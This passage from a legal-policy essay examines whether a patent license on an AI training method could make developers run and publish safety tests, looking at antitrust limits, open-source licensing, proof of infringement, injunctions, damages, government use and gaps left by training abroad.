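Some of the clauses that Vendrov and Kozak proposed would face worse problems under competition law. One would have a company agree to stop competing with the leading AI project, and an agreement between competitors not to compete is a very clear target for antitrust enforcement. Under another, everyone using the license might have to stop publishing work based on the licensed models after a drastic violation, which a court could see as a boycott. Good motives don't normally excuse such agreements, so a group of developers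 that wanted either clause would be wise to ask for an exemption first. A single owner who sets the same testing terms for everyone faces much less antitrust risk.

### How owners give permission away

The owner can lose control of the Method even if the patent license is well drafted, because programmers usually publish code with their papers and choose a standard license for it.

Under Apache 2.0, everyone who contributes code also grants a free, permanent license to any of their patent claims that the contribution necessarily infringes, either alone or combined with the software it joins. Only users who bring a patent suit over the software lose this license. If the owner of the Method released its training program under Apache 2.0, Tom would have the owner's permission to use that program to train a model to attack hospitals. The Apache license would not cover Ines, who wrote her own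 program from the paper, so the safety condition would still bind her and others who did the same, but not people who use the official code.

The owner can also give this permission by contributing to someone else's program. If one of its engineers, acting on the company's behalf, adds the Method to a popular training library that uses Apache 2.0, such as Hugging Face's, everyone who runs the library gets the same permission. If an unconnected programmer adds it, the patent is unaffected, because people can't license rights they don't own. A company that planned to use safety conditions would have to train its staff to check with a lawyer before contributing code, which many programmers would hate.

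The MIT License doesn't mention patents, but it lets anyone "use" and "sell" the software, which a patent owner could otherwise forbid. A court could find that an owner who grants these rights can't then sue people for exercising them. The Federal Circuit reasoned similarly in *TransCore v. Electronic Transaction Consultants* (2009), holding that a company that had promised not to sue over certain patents couldn't use a later, related patent to take back the rights it had granted. No appeals court seems to have decided whether the MIT License gives patent permission, so a patent owner who has released code under it can't count on enforcing a safety condition against people who run that code.

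### OpenMDW and the limits of open licensing

The Linux Foundation's model license, OpenMDW, covers a model and any data, documents and software that come with it. It lets people deal in all of these "without restriction", including under all patent rights "included or embodied" in them. A patent on a training method is clearly embodied in code that carries out the method, but less clearly in the weights that result. So a developer who releases only the weights under OpenMDW probably hasn't licensed the patent, while one who also releases the training code has licensed it to everyone who uses that code.

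In return, users have to keep the license and copyright notices with any copies they distribute. They can do this by putting a single file in the main folder (Gatto 2025, *AI Drives Need For New Open Source Licenses*). The only other condition is the defensive termination clause, which version 1.1 extended to copyright suits in May 2026.

Developers are adopting these terms. NVIDIA had put 19 models under version 1.1 by mid-August, according to Dolan, and ByteDance and IBM had used the earlier version. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), published on the license's own website, reported 48 groups of models from 12 publishers at the end of August. That is small compared with the tens of thousands of models under RAILs, but the publishers include large companies with many patents that chose a license with no safety terms.

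On August 13, 2026, the Linux Foundation asked the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which decides what counts as an open-source license, to approve version 1.1 of OpenMDW. The OSI's *August 2026 Archives by thread* (2026) lists 102 messages on its review forum that month, most of them about OpenMDW. People objected to the part about copyright. Hardly any of the dispute was about patents, since the OSI had been approving licenses that end when a licensee sues over patents for more than twenty years.

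Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, gave an example in the discussion of Dolan's request. A programmer finds that a model produces code much like hers and suspects that the developer trained it on her work. If she sues, she could lose the right to use the model and the software that came with it. Fontana could not think of an approved license that worked like this. Dolan answered that she would lose her license only if she claimed that the model or its accompanying materials infringed, not if her claim was about the model's output alone. He later found an approved license from the library organization OCLC that ends if the licensee brings any intellectual property suit against a contributor.

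Another lawyer, Pamela Chestek, argued to Dolan that a developer who just wants to run a model would have to give up any infringement claim to do so. Dolan thought critics were asking the OSI to apply an unwritten rule. But Fontana replied that earlier approvals don't bind the OSI, and that it can reject a license for failing to provide "software freedom" even if nobody can name a specific rule the license breaks. The argument was still going at the end of August.

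The draft license for the Method would fare far worse. Its ban on training models to break into computers conflicts with the OSI's rule against discriminating between fields of endeavor. The duty to test applies to everyone, so it is less obviously a limit on fields, but it would very likely fail the broader standard of software freedom. In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James describes open-source AI as letting people use, study, modify and share a system "without restriction" and without asking the owner's permission.

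An owner doesn't need the OSI's approval to enforce a patent. Meta's Llama models became popular under a license with use restrictions, and Dolan acknowledges that the models people most want often have licenses that don't meet the OSI's standards. But Meta was offering weights that were expensive to train, which are much harder to replace than most training methods.

A developer could still combine the two approaches by releasing the weights under OpenMDW and the training code under the safety license. Dolan confirmed during the review that one package can contain materials under different licenses. The developer would have to label every part carefully, though, because a single OpenMDW file in the main folder might license the patent to everyone who downloads the code.

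## Proving a breach and getting a remedy

Ines, the programmer who wrote her own version of the Method from the paper, trained a model with it and released the model without any tests, so her employer has infringed the patent. Premise 4 is that the owner can prove this and that a court will then order a remedy that changes the company's conduct. Suppose the owner is a nonprofit laboratory that lets everyone else use the Method for free and sells nothing itself.

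The laboratory can see immediately that the company has published no test results, which is part of the breach. This part shouldn't cause much trouble in court, because a company that claims to have a license normally has to prove it. Showing that the company used the Method at all is much harder, because it trained the model on private computers.

### Evidence from papers, models and leaks

Companies often describe their training in papers and blog posts, which patent owners can use as evidence. In one lawsuit over medical imaging software, AIIA accuses MVision of using its patented way of generating synthetic scans. Reed Smith's *AIIA v. MVision* explains that the complaint uses MVision's public materials to match the company's process to the patented one. The law firm warns that any company's white papers, talks and product pages could help a patent owner in the same way. If Ines's employer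 responds to this risk by publishing nothing about its training, the laboratory loses its best source of evidence.

The model itself may help prove a breach, depending on what the patent covers. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can see how the network is built, because software needs that information to run it. This makes it fairly easy to check an open model for a patented network design or a patented way of storing weights in fewer bits. If the company offers the model only through a website, outsiders can't see most of that evidence.

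A training formula leaves much less evidence in the finished model. For example, the leave-one-out version of GRPO is so close to the original that two companies could each use a different version and get practically the same model, even though only the company using the original would plainly have infringed a patent on it.

Researchers can infer some facts about a model's training from the model itself, but mostly facts about the data. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) lists techniques for telling whether a model trained on a particular example, what its training set was like overall, and which dataset it came from. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes a method that uses an open model's weights to pick texts from a large collection. Training on those texts produces a model that performs about as well. But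 the chosen texts may not be the ones the developer used, so they would be weak evidence in court.

Researchers have also tried to infer how a model was trained. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2018), Oh, Augustin and colleagues trained thousands of small networks to recognize handwritten digits. They then trained another program to guess details of a network from its answers, including which optimization algorithm had trained it, and it did better than chance. Training thousands of large language models for comparison would be too expensive, and nobody seems to have shown that a finished model reveals which reward formula its developer used.

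If the laboratory built a hidden mark into the Method, so that every model trained with it carried a detectable pattern, someone determined to infringe could leave the mark out. Their model would then lack the pattern, and if the patent claim listed the mark as a step, omitting it would also avoid the claim.

The laboratory could still learn what the company did if one of Ines's colleagues leaked it, and the rewards for whistleblowers in the CAITE proposal would make this more likely. A leak is more useful in a patent case than in a trade secret case. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* discusses xAI's allegation that departing employees copied its source code before joining OpenAI. Even if they did, xAI would still have to trace the code into OpenAI's systems, which requires access to them. The laboratory doesn't need to prove copying, so a single settings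 file from the training run might be enough.

### Getting the company's records

Once a lawsuit is under way, an American court can order each side to hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery. The company's training code and logs would probably show whether it used the Method. But the laboratory has to file a plausible complaint first, and it may need those documents to write one.

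Authors suing over copyright have already run into this problem. In August 2025 a federal judge dismissed a group of authors' direct infringement claim. In *Hidden Details of AI Training Data Set Creates Dilemma*, Morgante (2025) links the ruling to the secrecy of training data. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) find that AI cases often settle or fail, even when the claimant has a good argument, because the decisive facts are inside proprietary models and logs. They also blame unequal expertise and resources, which would put a small nonprofit at a disadvantage.

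If a product was probably made by a patented process, and the patent owner has made a reasonable effort to find out but couldn't, an American court can presume that it was and leave the maker to prove otherwise. This rule applies only to products, and in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) the Federal Circuit held that information produced by a patented research method is not a product. A court might decide the same about a model's weights, in which case the presumption would not apply to them.

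If the complaint survives, the laboratory's position improves a lot. Sterne Kessler's *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* reports that courts have compelled AI companies to produce training data. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the court could use that data to see the copied work and find infringement without a trial on that issue. There is no obvious reason why training code would be harder to obtain.

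Some patent owners are now suing AI developers. In September 2026, Many Worlds 2T Innovations accused OpenAI of infringing five patents (Quinn, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation*). In November, a Texas company sued Anthropic over patents on attention, the central mechanism of the Transformer (Law360, *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents*). Both cases are too recent to show whether the owners can prove what happened in training.

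### The company's defenses

Ines's employer would probably start by denying infringement. It would look for any step in the patent claim that its engineers skipped or changed, and the laboratory would answer that the change was trivial.

The company would also argue that the patent is invalid because the Method was already known, was obvious, or is an abstract idea. In court, it must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. The patent office applies a lower standard, so companies often go there as well. In the usual procedure, *inter partes review*, a company asks the office's appeal board to cancel claims because of earlier patents or publications. It can't argue in that review that the claims are abstract, but it can still do so in court.

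This route has become much harder to use. According to the USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics* (2026), the office granted 68% of petitions for review in the 2024 fiscal year but only 38% between October 2025 and June 2026. For electrical and computer patents, the category most likely to include the Method, the recent figure was 34%. The office's director now decides which petitions go ahead, and turned down 60% of those considered at the first stage without considering their merits.

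Patents that do get reviewed often fail. The USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics FY 26 Q2 Outcome Roundup* (2026) counts 244 final decisions between October 2025 and March 2026. The board rejected every claim at issue in 149 of them and upheld every claim in 49. The law firm Finnegan (2026) counted a later set of 72 decisions, and no claims survived in 34 of them. Based on these figures, a petition against a computer patent has perhaps a one in five or one in six chance of eliminating all the challenged claims, ignoring settlements. This estimate is rough because many of the patents in those final decisions entered review under the older, looser practice.

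An owner that builds nothing may even be safer from review than other owners. Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report* (2026) puts the review rate in the first quarter of 2026 at 24.6% for petitions against non-practicing entities and 40.5% for those against operating companies. Companies have responded by filing fewer petitions. Above the Law (2026), citing figures from the legal data company Lex Machina, reports 201 petitions in the first half of 2026, compared with more than 1,200 in each of the previous two years.

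Companies can still ask for *ex parte reexamination*, in which an examiner looks at the patent again with little further input from the challenger. Requests rose 66% in 2025 to a record, according to Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report* for that year. Even so, the laboratory's patent is safer from challenges at the patent office than it would have been in 2024, though a new director could reverse that.

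### Cost and time

The laboratory has to pay for all this. The American Intellectual Property Law Association (AIPLA) asks lawyers what patent cases cost. Its *Report of the Economic Survey 2025* (2025) gives these median costs for a dispute over one patent.

| What the defendant could lose | Cost through discovery and early rulings | Cost through trial and any appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $1 million | $250,000 | $450,000 |
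| $1 million to $10 million | $450,000 | $750,000 |
| $10 million to $25 million | $750,000 | $2 million |
| $25 million or more | $2 million | $3.5 million |

A patent-office review of a computer patent adds a median cost of $355,000 through the hearing, according to a survey of lawyers. The survey is small, with 34 lawyers answering the main questions about infringement suits, and averages are higher than medians in most categories. Each side in an American patent case normally pays its own lawyers, even if it wins.

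A typical case also takes about two and a half years to reach trial. Cornerstone Research's *Intellectual Property Litigation* gives a median of 914 days for patent cases between 2015 and 2025. The median was 1,031 days for the 200 or so cases tried from 2021 to 2023, according to an earlier Lex Machina report described by Above the Law. Times vary widely by court. For civil cases of all kinds, U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* (2025) gives a median time to finish a case at trial of 24.2 months in the Eastern District of Texas and 42.3 months in Delaware.

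Leading AI developers usually replace their best models within months. By the time a jury decided whether Ines's employer had infringed, the untested model would probably be several generations old, and anyone it could help with a weapon would have had access to it for years.

A patent suit can take more than two years to reach a ruling on an injunction, even in the Eastern District of Texas, one of the faster courts. Collision Communications sued Samsung there over wireless technology in December 2023, two months before DeepSeek published GRPO. It won a jury verdict in October 2025, nine months after DeepSeek released R1, and the judge ruled on its request for an injunction in May 2026. If Samsung had been training language models with a patented method, it could have trained several before the verdict.

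A win at trial usually survives appeal. Lex Machina counted nearly 500 patent appeals from district courts decided on the merits between 2023 and 2025. The side that lost in district court won its appeal outright in only 11% of them, although it got at least part of what it wanted in about a third.

### Injunctions after eBay

The laboratory cares more about tests than money, so it would like an injunction, a court order to stop infringing. American courts used to grant these almost automatically to patent owners who won. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court ended that practice. The owner now has to show four things:

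- infringement has done it irreparable harm
- money can't adequately compensate for that harm
- the balance of hardships between the two sides favors an injunction
- an injunction would not harm the public interest

Patent owners that sell competing products can often show that they lose customers to infringers. Cornerstone Research finds that these owners get the overwhelming majority of injunctions, while owners that don't use their inventions get them only occasionally. An early, temporary order would suit the laboratory best because of the delay before trial, but the laboratory would have to show, before seeing most of the evidence, that it was likely to win. Owners asked for such orders in only 0.7% of patent cases in 2025.

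The laboratory has no customers to lose and has offered the Method to everyone for free, so it is awkward for it to argue that one more user causes irreparable harm. Its best reply is that it required safety tests in return, and that no sum of money would replace them. The appeals court in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, the open-source copyright case, accepted that people who give software away can have real interests in their license terms. But when the case went back, the trial judge still refused a preliminary injunction because Jacobsen hadn't produced evidence of actual harm.

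The Supreme Court said in *eBay* that some owners who prefer to license their patents, such as university researchers, might qualify for an injunction. In 2007 a Texas judge granted one to CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, over patents used in Wi-Fi. He reasoned that infringement could reduce the agency's licensing income and, with it, its research opportunities. A laboratory that licenses its patents for free can't make that argument, because it has no licensing income to lose.

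Judges and officials have become somewhat more sympathetic to such patent owners. The patent office and the Justice Department have filed three briefs supporting stronger remedies, two in court cases and one at the International Trade Commission, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). The first court case ended without a decision on the point because the patent owner had withdrawn its request for an injunction by July 2025, as RPX's *Motion Drawing US Government's Interest in Expanding Access to Injunctive Relief* (2025) reports. The second was Collision's case against Samsung.

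Judge Rodney Gilstrap's opinion in *Collision Communications, Inc. v. Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd* (FindLaw) is encouraging for the laboratory, even though he refused Collision an injunction. He agreed with the government that an owner with no products can suffer irreparable harm, since patents can be hard to value. He found that Collision had shown such harm, and that money was inadequate even though Collision had been willing to license its patents. He refused the injunction because Collision had offered almost nothing specific on hardship or the public interest. He also noted that Collision had told the jury there were no good substitutes for its technology, then claimed that Samsung could easily stop using it.

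The laboratory could do better than Collision on the last two points. Ines's employer could avoid most of the hardship by running $1 million of tests on its next model, and the public has an interest in those tests. The first two points would be harder, because Collision persuaded Judge Gilstrap partly by having lost a competition to supply Samsung, and the laboratory was never trying to sell anything. Gilstrap's view also doesn't bind other judges.

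Even an injunction might not cover the model that caused the dispute. An order not to use the Method would stop the company from training another model with it. Running the finished model involves no step of the Method, so the company could argue that it was free to keep selling access to it.

### Germany and the Unified Patent Court

If the company had trained the model in Germany, and the laboratory had a patent there and won its case, the court would normally grant an injunction. Germany changed its law in 2021 to let courts refuse or adjust an injunction that would be disproportionate, but Cornerstone Research reports that courts rarely do so. Separate German courts decide infringement and validity, so a patent owner can sometimes get an injunction before a court has decided whether the patent is valid.

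The Unified Patent Court, which opened in June 2023, can issue one injunction covering all its member countries. It often decides a case in 12 to 18 months, which is much faster than most American courts but still slow compared with the lifespan of an AI model. If a patent owner has reasonable evidence of infringement, the court can also order an inspection of a company's premises before a full lawsuit begins. For a patent on a training method, that inspection could be as valuable as the injunction.

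These courts carry an added risk for a small owner, because the loser normally pays at least part of the winner's costs. The laboratory would also need a European patent, which is harder to get for a method that mainly saves computation.

### What a free license does to damages

In the United States, the laboratory may receive only money as a remedy. An infringer must pay at least a *reasonable royalty*, which courts often estimate by imagining what the two sides would have agreed to just before the infringement began. The royalties the owner has charged others are important evidence.

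Suppose Ines's employer spent about $50 million on its training run, saved $5 million by using the Method, and skipped tests that would have cost $1 million. The company would tell the jury that the laboratory usually licenses the Method for free. The laboratory would answer that the free license was only for people who tested, and that the company would have paid up to $5 million rather than use the older method. A jury could accept this and award part of the saving. But the laboratory has no paid licenses to support a figure, so the award could easily be small, and might be less than the $450,000 the laboratory might spend on the case.

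Suppose the license charged a published fee of $2 million for each large training run, waived for anyone who runs the tests and publishes the results. The laboratory could present $2 million as its price for untested use. Because Ines never agreed to the fee, it would be evidence of a reasonable royalty, not a contractual penalty. If the jury accepted the figure, and the company also spent the median $750,000 on its defense, breaking the rules would cost it $2.75 million.

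That still might not deter the company. The tests cost $1 million, so a company that cared only about money would skip them unless it thought it had at least a 36% chance of being sued and losing. A judge can triple the damages if the company infringed deliberately, which would raise the total to $6.75 million and lower that threshold to 15%. If the method leaves no trace in the finished model, the chance of being sued and losing may be below even 15%.

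The laboratory also can't raise the fee much, because few companies would agree to pay more than the $5 million the Method saves. If companies may pay the fee instead of testing, a rich one can lawfully release an untested model for $2 million. If they may not, nobody ever pays the fee, and a company that skips the tests can argue that the laboratory made up the amount.

Larger awards are possible when the infringer sells a lot of the product. A jury awarded Collision over $445 million. But Cornerstone Research puts the median award in patent cases in the low single-digit millions, and a royalty based on the savings from one training run would be closer to that range than to Collision's award.

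### Government use

A patent owner cannot get an injunction against the United States government. If the government uses the patent without a license, section 1498 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code only lets the owner sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims. The same rule protects a contractor that uses the invention for the government with the government's authorization or consent, and federal contracts often include that consent in advance.

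Suppose the military hires Ines's employer to train a model that breaks into foreign computer networks. The draft license withholds permission for this, but the laboratory can't stop the company. The laboratory can ask the government for a royalty, though the government could argue for a low one because the laboratory gives the Method away. The company is protected only when it works for the government, so it would still infringe if it used the Method to train a model for its commercial customers.

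State governments are a smaller gap in enforcement. In *Florida Prepaid v. College Savings Bank* (1999), the Supreme Court held that patent owners can't make a state pay damages in federal court without its consent. That immunity generally covers public universities, many of which do AI research. An owner can still seek an injunction against the officials responsible, but would have to satisfy the *eBay* test to get one.

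A safety condition in a patent is therefore no use against the American military, which may be the user some developers most want to restrict.

### Companies that comply without a lawsuit

Supporters of the proposal can reasonably say that most of this will never matter, because large companies follow licenses to avoid legal trouble. A patent gives them more reason to do so than a RAIL does. Once a company's lawyers know about the patent, ignoring it could lead to triple damages. A lawsuit would also let the laboratory's experts examine the company's training code and logs, which a leading AI developer might consider worse than paying $2 million. The risk of being sued is real. The Global Legal Post's *US district court patent filings hit 10-year high in 2025* (2026) reports 4,547 new patent cases in 2025, 49 of them against Apple.

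For a company that already tests its models, compliance takes almost no extra work. It would publish its results and use the Method without worrying. A company that does some testing but keeps the results to itself might publish them so that it could do the same. That would improve safety, but it would never appear in court records.

But large companies don't always give in. Samsung took Collision's case to trial, and the jury found that Samsung had infringed deliberately. Collision complained to the judge that companies prefer endless litigation when license fees would cost more than their lawyers. A company that is confident of defeating the patent, or of hiding how it trained its models, may likewise risk a lawsuit if the safety tests would cost more than its lawyers.

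The argument about legal risk also leaves out people with little to lose. A startup with no assets can't pay a $2 million award, and it may have closed before the trial. Someone who posts a model under a false name doesn't have a legal department, and the laboratory would have to find them before it could sue. The model would stay online in the meantime.

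## Where the patent does not reach

Ines's employer could avoid most of these legal risks by training its next model in a country where the laboratory has no patent. Premise 5 is that the patent applies where the conduct takes place, and nobody grants a worldwide patent. A US patent covers acts in the United States. Under the EPO's *European Patent Convention*, a European patent gives its owner the same rights in each country it covers as a national patent would, and national law governs infringement.

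### What it costs to cover several countries

An international application only postpones the choice of countries, usually until 30 months after the first filing. The laboratory then has to guess where people might use the Method dangerously over the next eighteen years or so.

The table gives approximate official fees for one simple patent held by a large applicant, at 2025 rates and converted to dollars. It leaves out lawyers' and translators' fees, which are usually much higher than the official fees for getting a patent.

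| Where | Getting the patent | Keeping it for the full 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $3,300 | $14,500 |
| 18 EU countries, through a single "unitary" patent | $8,000 | $41,000 |
| China | $500 | $11,500 |

The total is just under $80,000 for one method, or about $950,000 for a dozen. Upkeep fees rise steeply as a patent ages, and few training methods will still matter after ten years. If the laboratory let all three patents lapse at that point, it would pay about $25,000 per method. Patents in Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf states would add to the cost.

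A company could easily afford this, and a well-funded nonprofit could afford it for its best methods. The bigger problem is that a company can skip the tests by working in just one suitable country where the laboratory has no patent.

### A model trained in Malaysia

Suppose the laboratory has patents in the United States and the European Union but not in Malaysia. Ines's employer rents a data center there, trains a model with the Method, skips the tests and posts the weights for anyone to download.

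No court seems to have decided how these rules apply to AI weights, so most of the answers below are inferences from cases about other things.

| What the company does | Does it infringe the American or European patent? | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model in Malaysia | No | Statutes and court rulings |
| Lets Americans download the weights | Perhaps | Rulings on other kinds of data, which point both ways |
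| Lets Germans download the weights | Perhaps, if the weights are technical enough | Rulings on video data and a genetic test, plus commentary |
| Keeps the weights in Malaysia and sells answers online | Probably not, if the patent covers only training | Inference from rulings |
| Ships a robot to the US with the weights inside | Perhaps, and customs might be able to stop it | Statute and commentary |

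### Downloaded weights in the United States

Before 1988, a company could use a US-patented process abroad and sell the results to Americans, and the patent owner couldn't sue in federal district court. As Cotropia (2007) told a Senate committee, the owner could only ask the International Trade Commission (ITC), a federal agency, to keep the goods out. Congress then added section 271(g) to the patent statute. Under that section, anyone who imports, sells or uses in the United States "a product which is made by" a process patented there infringes the patent.

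The main obstacle to treating weights as a product is the Federal Circuit's decision in *Bayer AG v. Housey Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2003). Housey had patented a way of screening substances for their effect on a protein, and accused Bayer of importing knowledge gained by using it. The court limited section 271(g) to manufactured physical goods, which excludes information. According to a Berkeley Technology Law Journal case note of the same name, the judges relied partly on the section's two exceptions. These cover products that later processes have "materially changed" and products that have become trivial parts of something else, and the judges thought both assumed a tangible object.

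Ines's employer would call the weights information, because they are only a list of numbers. The laboratory would answer that Bayer had imported facts about drugs, whereas a weights file is something people copy, install and run. Its best precedent is *CNET Networks, Inc. v. Etilize, Inc.* (2007), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Workers in Pakistan had compiled a catalog of goods from shopping websites, and American retailers downloaded it as a data file. The judge considered the file "a physical article no different from a product catalog" printed on paper, and refused to dismiss the claim under section 271(g).

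Like the catalog, the weights are a file that the patented method creates directly and that ends up on American hard drives. But the judge also stressed that people buy and sell catalogs but not emails. Ines's employer is giving its weights away, so it could argue that they are closer to emails. The laboratory would have a stronger case against a developer that sold copies of its weights.

Two other trial courts have considered claims over digital files, according to SLW's *Yangaroo v. Destiny Media Tech (E.D. Wisc. 2010)*. In 2009 a California judge let a claim over digital models of teeth go ahead. In 2010 a Wisconsin judge rejected a claim over music files because the patented method distributed files that already existed. A training method creates something new, so it is closer to the California case.

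A later appeals ruling in another dental case makes the laboratory's position less secure. ClearCorrect scanned patients' teeth in the United States, had a Pakistani company design digital models for straightening them, and received the models over the internet. A Federal Circuit majority held in *ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. ITC* (2015) that the ITC has power only over imported "articles", and that electronic transmissions of data are not articles.

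*ClearCorrect* concerned the ITC's powers, not section 271(g). But according to one treatise, *Chapter §18.03 Importation Under 35 U.S.C. §271(g)*, the legislative history suggests that Congress aimed section 271(g) at the same "articles". If so, an appeals court could easily conclude that downloaded weights fall outside section 271(g) as well as the ITC's powers. The *CNET* decision came eight years before *ClearCorrect*, and it doesn't bind other courts.

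The laboratory can improve its chances by wording its claims carefully. CNET's claims covered creating a catalog "stored on computer readable media", and SLW advises patent owners to claim a way of making a program or data product whenever they can. A claim to producing and storing a file of trained weights would be safer than a claim to improving a model's answers.

Even then, the company could escape liability under the "materially changed" exception. If it used the Method early in training and then trained the model in other ways for weeks, it could argue that the finished weights were no longer the Method's product. Nobody knows how much further training would be enough. Dividing the work among several foreign contractors would not help the company, because the Federal Circuit held in *Syngenta v. Willowood* that section 271(g) doesn't require one company to perform every step (Norton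 Rose Fulbright, *For infringement under 35 USC 271(g), must a single entity perform*).

### Blocking imports at the border

Under *ClearCorrect*, the ITC can stop the import of a physical object that carries data, but not a download of the same data. According to Finnegan (2015), the dissenting judge complained that the decision "locked the International Trade Commission into technological antiquity".

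In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Fues and Garg (2026), in *AI and Section 337 Investigations*, doubt that this will change the rule on downloads, because the Federal Circuit had already rejected the ITC's reading when courts still deferred to agencies. They expect future AI cases to concern devices such as phones, cars and smart glasses.

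The laboratory might be able to get the US International Trade Commission (ITC) to block a robot that arrives with the weights in its memory. The ITC usually finishes an investigation within 16 months, well before a typical patent trial. Klarquist's *Sec. 271(g) Infringement* notes that the exceptions for changed products and trivial parts don't apply at the ITC. But the patent owner has to show significant American investment connected to an article that uses the patent. A nonprofit that sells nothing would probably have to rely on its American licensees' products.

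### Downloaded weights in Europe

Article 64(2) of the European Patent Convention extends a patent on a process to "the products directly obtained by such process". Germany's highest civil court has twice considered whether data can be such a product.

In a 2012 case about encoding video for DVDs, it held that encoded data can be a product of the patented process even without a physical form, and that copying the data onto new discs doesn't change this, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Data as a product directly obtained by a process*.

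Four years later the same court ruled against a patent owner over a genetic test for diagnosing leukemia. The defendants had run the test outside Germany and sent the results to German customers. Kommer (2017), in *Big Data, products & processes*, explains that data counts as a product only if the process gives it technical characteristics that someone could claim in a product patent. A report that a patient has a certain mutation doesn't qualify.

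Weights are more like the video data, because a machine uses them directly and the process determines what they contain. But they could fail the test of technical character. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute argued in 2021 that AI models are numeric functions, which are patentable only as part of a specific technical application. On that view, weights for steering a robot might qualify, while weights for a general chatbot might not.

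Even if the weights are protected, things made with the model's help probably aren't. HGF's *T 0847/24* (2026) describes an EPO appeal board's decision on a patented computer method for designing custom implants. The board said the method directly produced only design data, because making the implant took further steps that the claim didn't mention. National courts decide infringement and could disagree, but a machine part designed by a model looks even further removed from the model's training method.

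### Answers from a server abroad

Ines's employer could avoid the argument about downloads by keeping the weights in Malaysia and selling access online. Only the model's answers would then reach American and European users. The Method produces weights, not answers, and in *Bayer* the court refused to treat a drug as the product of a process that had only helped to identify it.

A patent that also covered running the model would work better. In American law, its reach would depend on whether it claimed a method or a system. A company infringes a method claim by use only if every step takes place in the United States. People can use a patented system in the United States even if part of it is abroad, as long as they control it and benefit from it in the United States. In *NTP v. Research in Motion* (2005), the BlackBerry's relay in Canada therefore did not protect its maker from an email system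 patent.

British judges have taken a similar view. William Hill ran a gambling system for British customers from a server in Antigua or Curaçao, and argued that a British patent therefore did not cover it. GJE's *Can an AI patent stop a copycat in another jurisdiction* recounts that the trial judge thought it would be "monstrous" to let a defendant avoid infringement this way, and that the appeal court agreed. Japan's Supreme Court reached a comparable result in 2025 over a video service with servers in the United States, but countries have not agreed on a common rule.

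Claiming the Method as a training system would not achieve the same thing. In *CNET*, the judge also considered claims to a system for compiling catalogs and held that American customers used the catalog, not the system that made it. Likewise, someone who asks a chatbot a question doesn't operate the computers that trained it. To reach foreign servers, the laboratory needs a claim on something that happens when people use the model, such as how the network processes a question, and many training methods include nothing of that kind to claim.

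The laboratory would also have to find out where the training took place. GJE reports that Getty Images dropped a copyright claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator because it couldn't establish that the training had happened in Britain. Copyright owners face the same problem when training happens abroad. Rättzén argues that developers can train on copied works in a country that allows it, then offer the finished model elsewhere.

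### Code sent abroad and split training

Suppose the company's engineers in California write the training program and send it to Malaysia. Under section 271(f), a company can be liable for exporting components that someone combines into a patented invention abroad. *Extraterritorial Patent Infringement* (Kohli) explains how this rule applies to gene-editing tools. In *Microsoft v. AT&T* (2007), Microsoft had sent master copies of Windows to foreign computer makers, which installed copies they made themselves. The Supreme Court held that Microsoft was not liable because the installed copies had not come from the United States.

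A data center in Malaysia would also make its own copies of the training program. Even if it didn't, section 271(f) wouldn't help the laboratory, because the Federal Circuit held in *Cardiac Pacemakers v. St. Jude Medical* (2009) that the section doesn't apply to method patents.

The laboratory also could not easily accuse the engineers of inducing infringement, because nobody carried out the Method in the United States. In *CNET*, the judge rejected a similar argument, even while assuming that the American company had directed the work in Pakistan.

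A company could also divide the training between countries. With a method like GRPO, it could generate and score the answers in Malaysia and adjust the weights in Texas. Because some steps happen abroad, the company doesn't infringe a claim that lists all of them. It also imports only scored answers, not a finished product of the Method. Loyola Law School (2013) described this gap in a dispute over materials for the F-22 fighter, which had gone through only part of a patented process before they reached the United States.

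Dividing training this way is technically feasible. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-2 on answers generated by computers around the world.

A patent lawyer could close much of this gap by writing a claim around what the computer in Texas does. The claim might cover *receiving* a group of scored answers, comparing each score with the average, and adjusting the weights, all of which would take place in the United States. German law may offer more protection to patent owners who didn't plan ahead in this way. A reader's comment beneath Kommer's article cites a Düsseldorf case in which a defendant could infringe even though some steps took place abroad, because other steps and the commercial benefit were in Germany.

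### China as a place to enforce a patent

China matters more than Malaysia because Chinese companies train leading models in China, and a laboratory without a Chinese patent cannot impose conditions on how they do it. A Chinese patent would be cheap to get if the Method passed the Chinese patent office's technical and ethical tests.

Chinese courts may suit the laboratory well. They usually grant an injunction to a patent owner who wins, whereas an American court would make the laboratory satisfy the *eBay* test. Renjun Bian's *Patent Litigation in China* (2018) found that patent owners won about 80% of the infringement cases decided in 2014, and that foreign owners did better than Chinese ones. Foreign owners may have done better because they sue only when they have a strong case, not because the courts favor them.

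The win rate is also weak evidence of how a case against a national champion in AI would go. In 2020 a court in Wuhan ordered the American company InterDigital to suspend a patent case in India against the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, and threatened it with a fine of a million yuan a day. The European Union challenged such orders at the World Trade Organization and won in 2025. If a foreign nonprofit asked a Chinese court to stop DeepSeek from training its next model, politics might matter more than the win rate.

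Proof would be difficult even with a neutral judge. China has no equivalent of American discovery, so the laboratory would have to gather much of the evidence itself. Under Chinese law, the accused company has to prove that it used a different process only if the patented process makes a new product, and it is unclear whether a language model would count as one. When a patent owner can't prove its losses, damages are normally limited to 5 million yuan (about $700,000), which is less than the $1 million the safety tests would cost in the earlier example.

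### Conditions set by Chinese patent owners

Chinese owners, who account for most generative AI patent filings, could attach their own conditions. Most Chinese applicants file only in China, so most of these patents apply only to people who train models there. But Tencent and Baidu also hold American patents, so they could set terms for developers in California.

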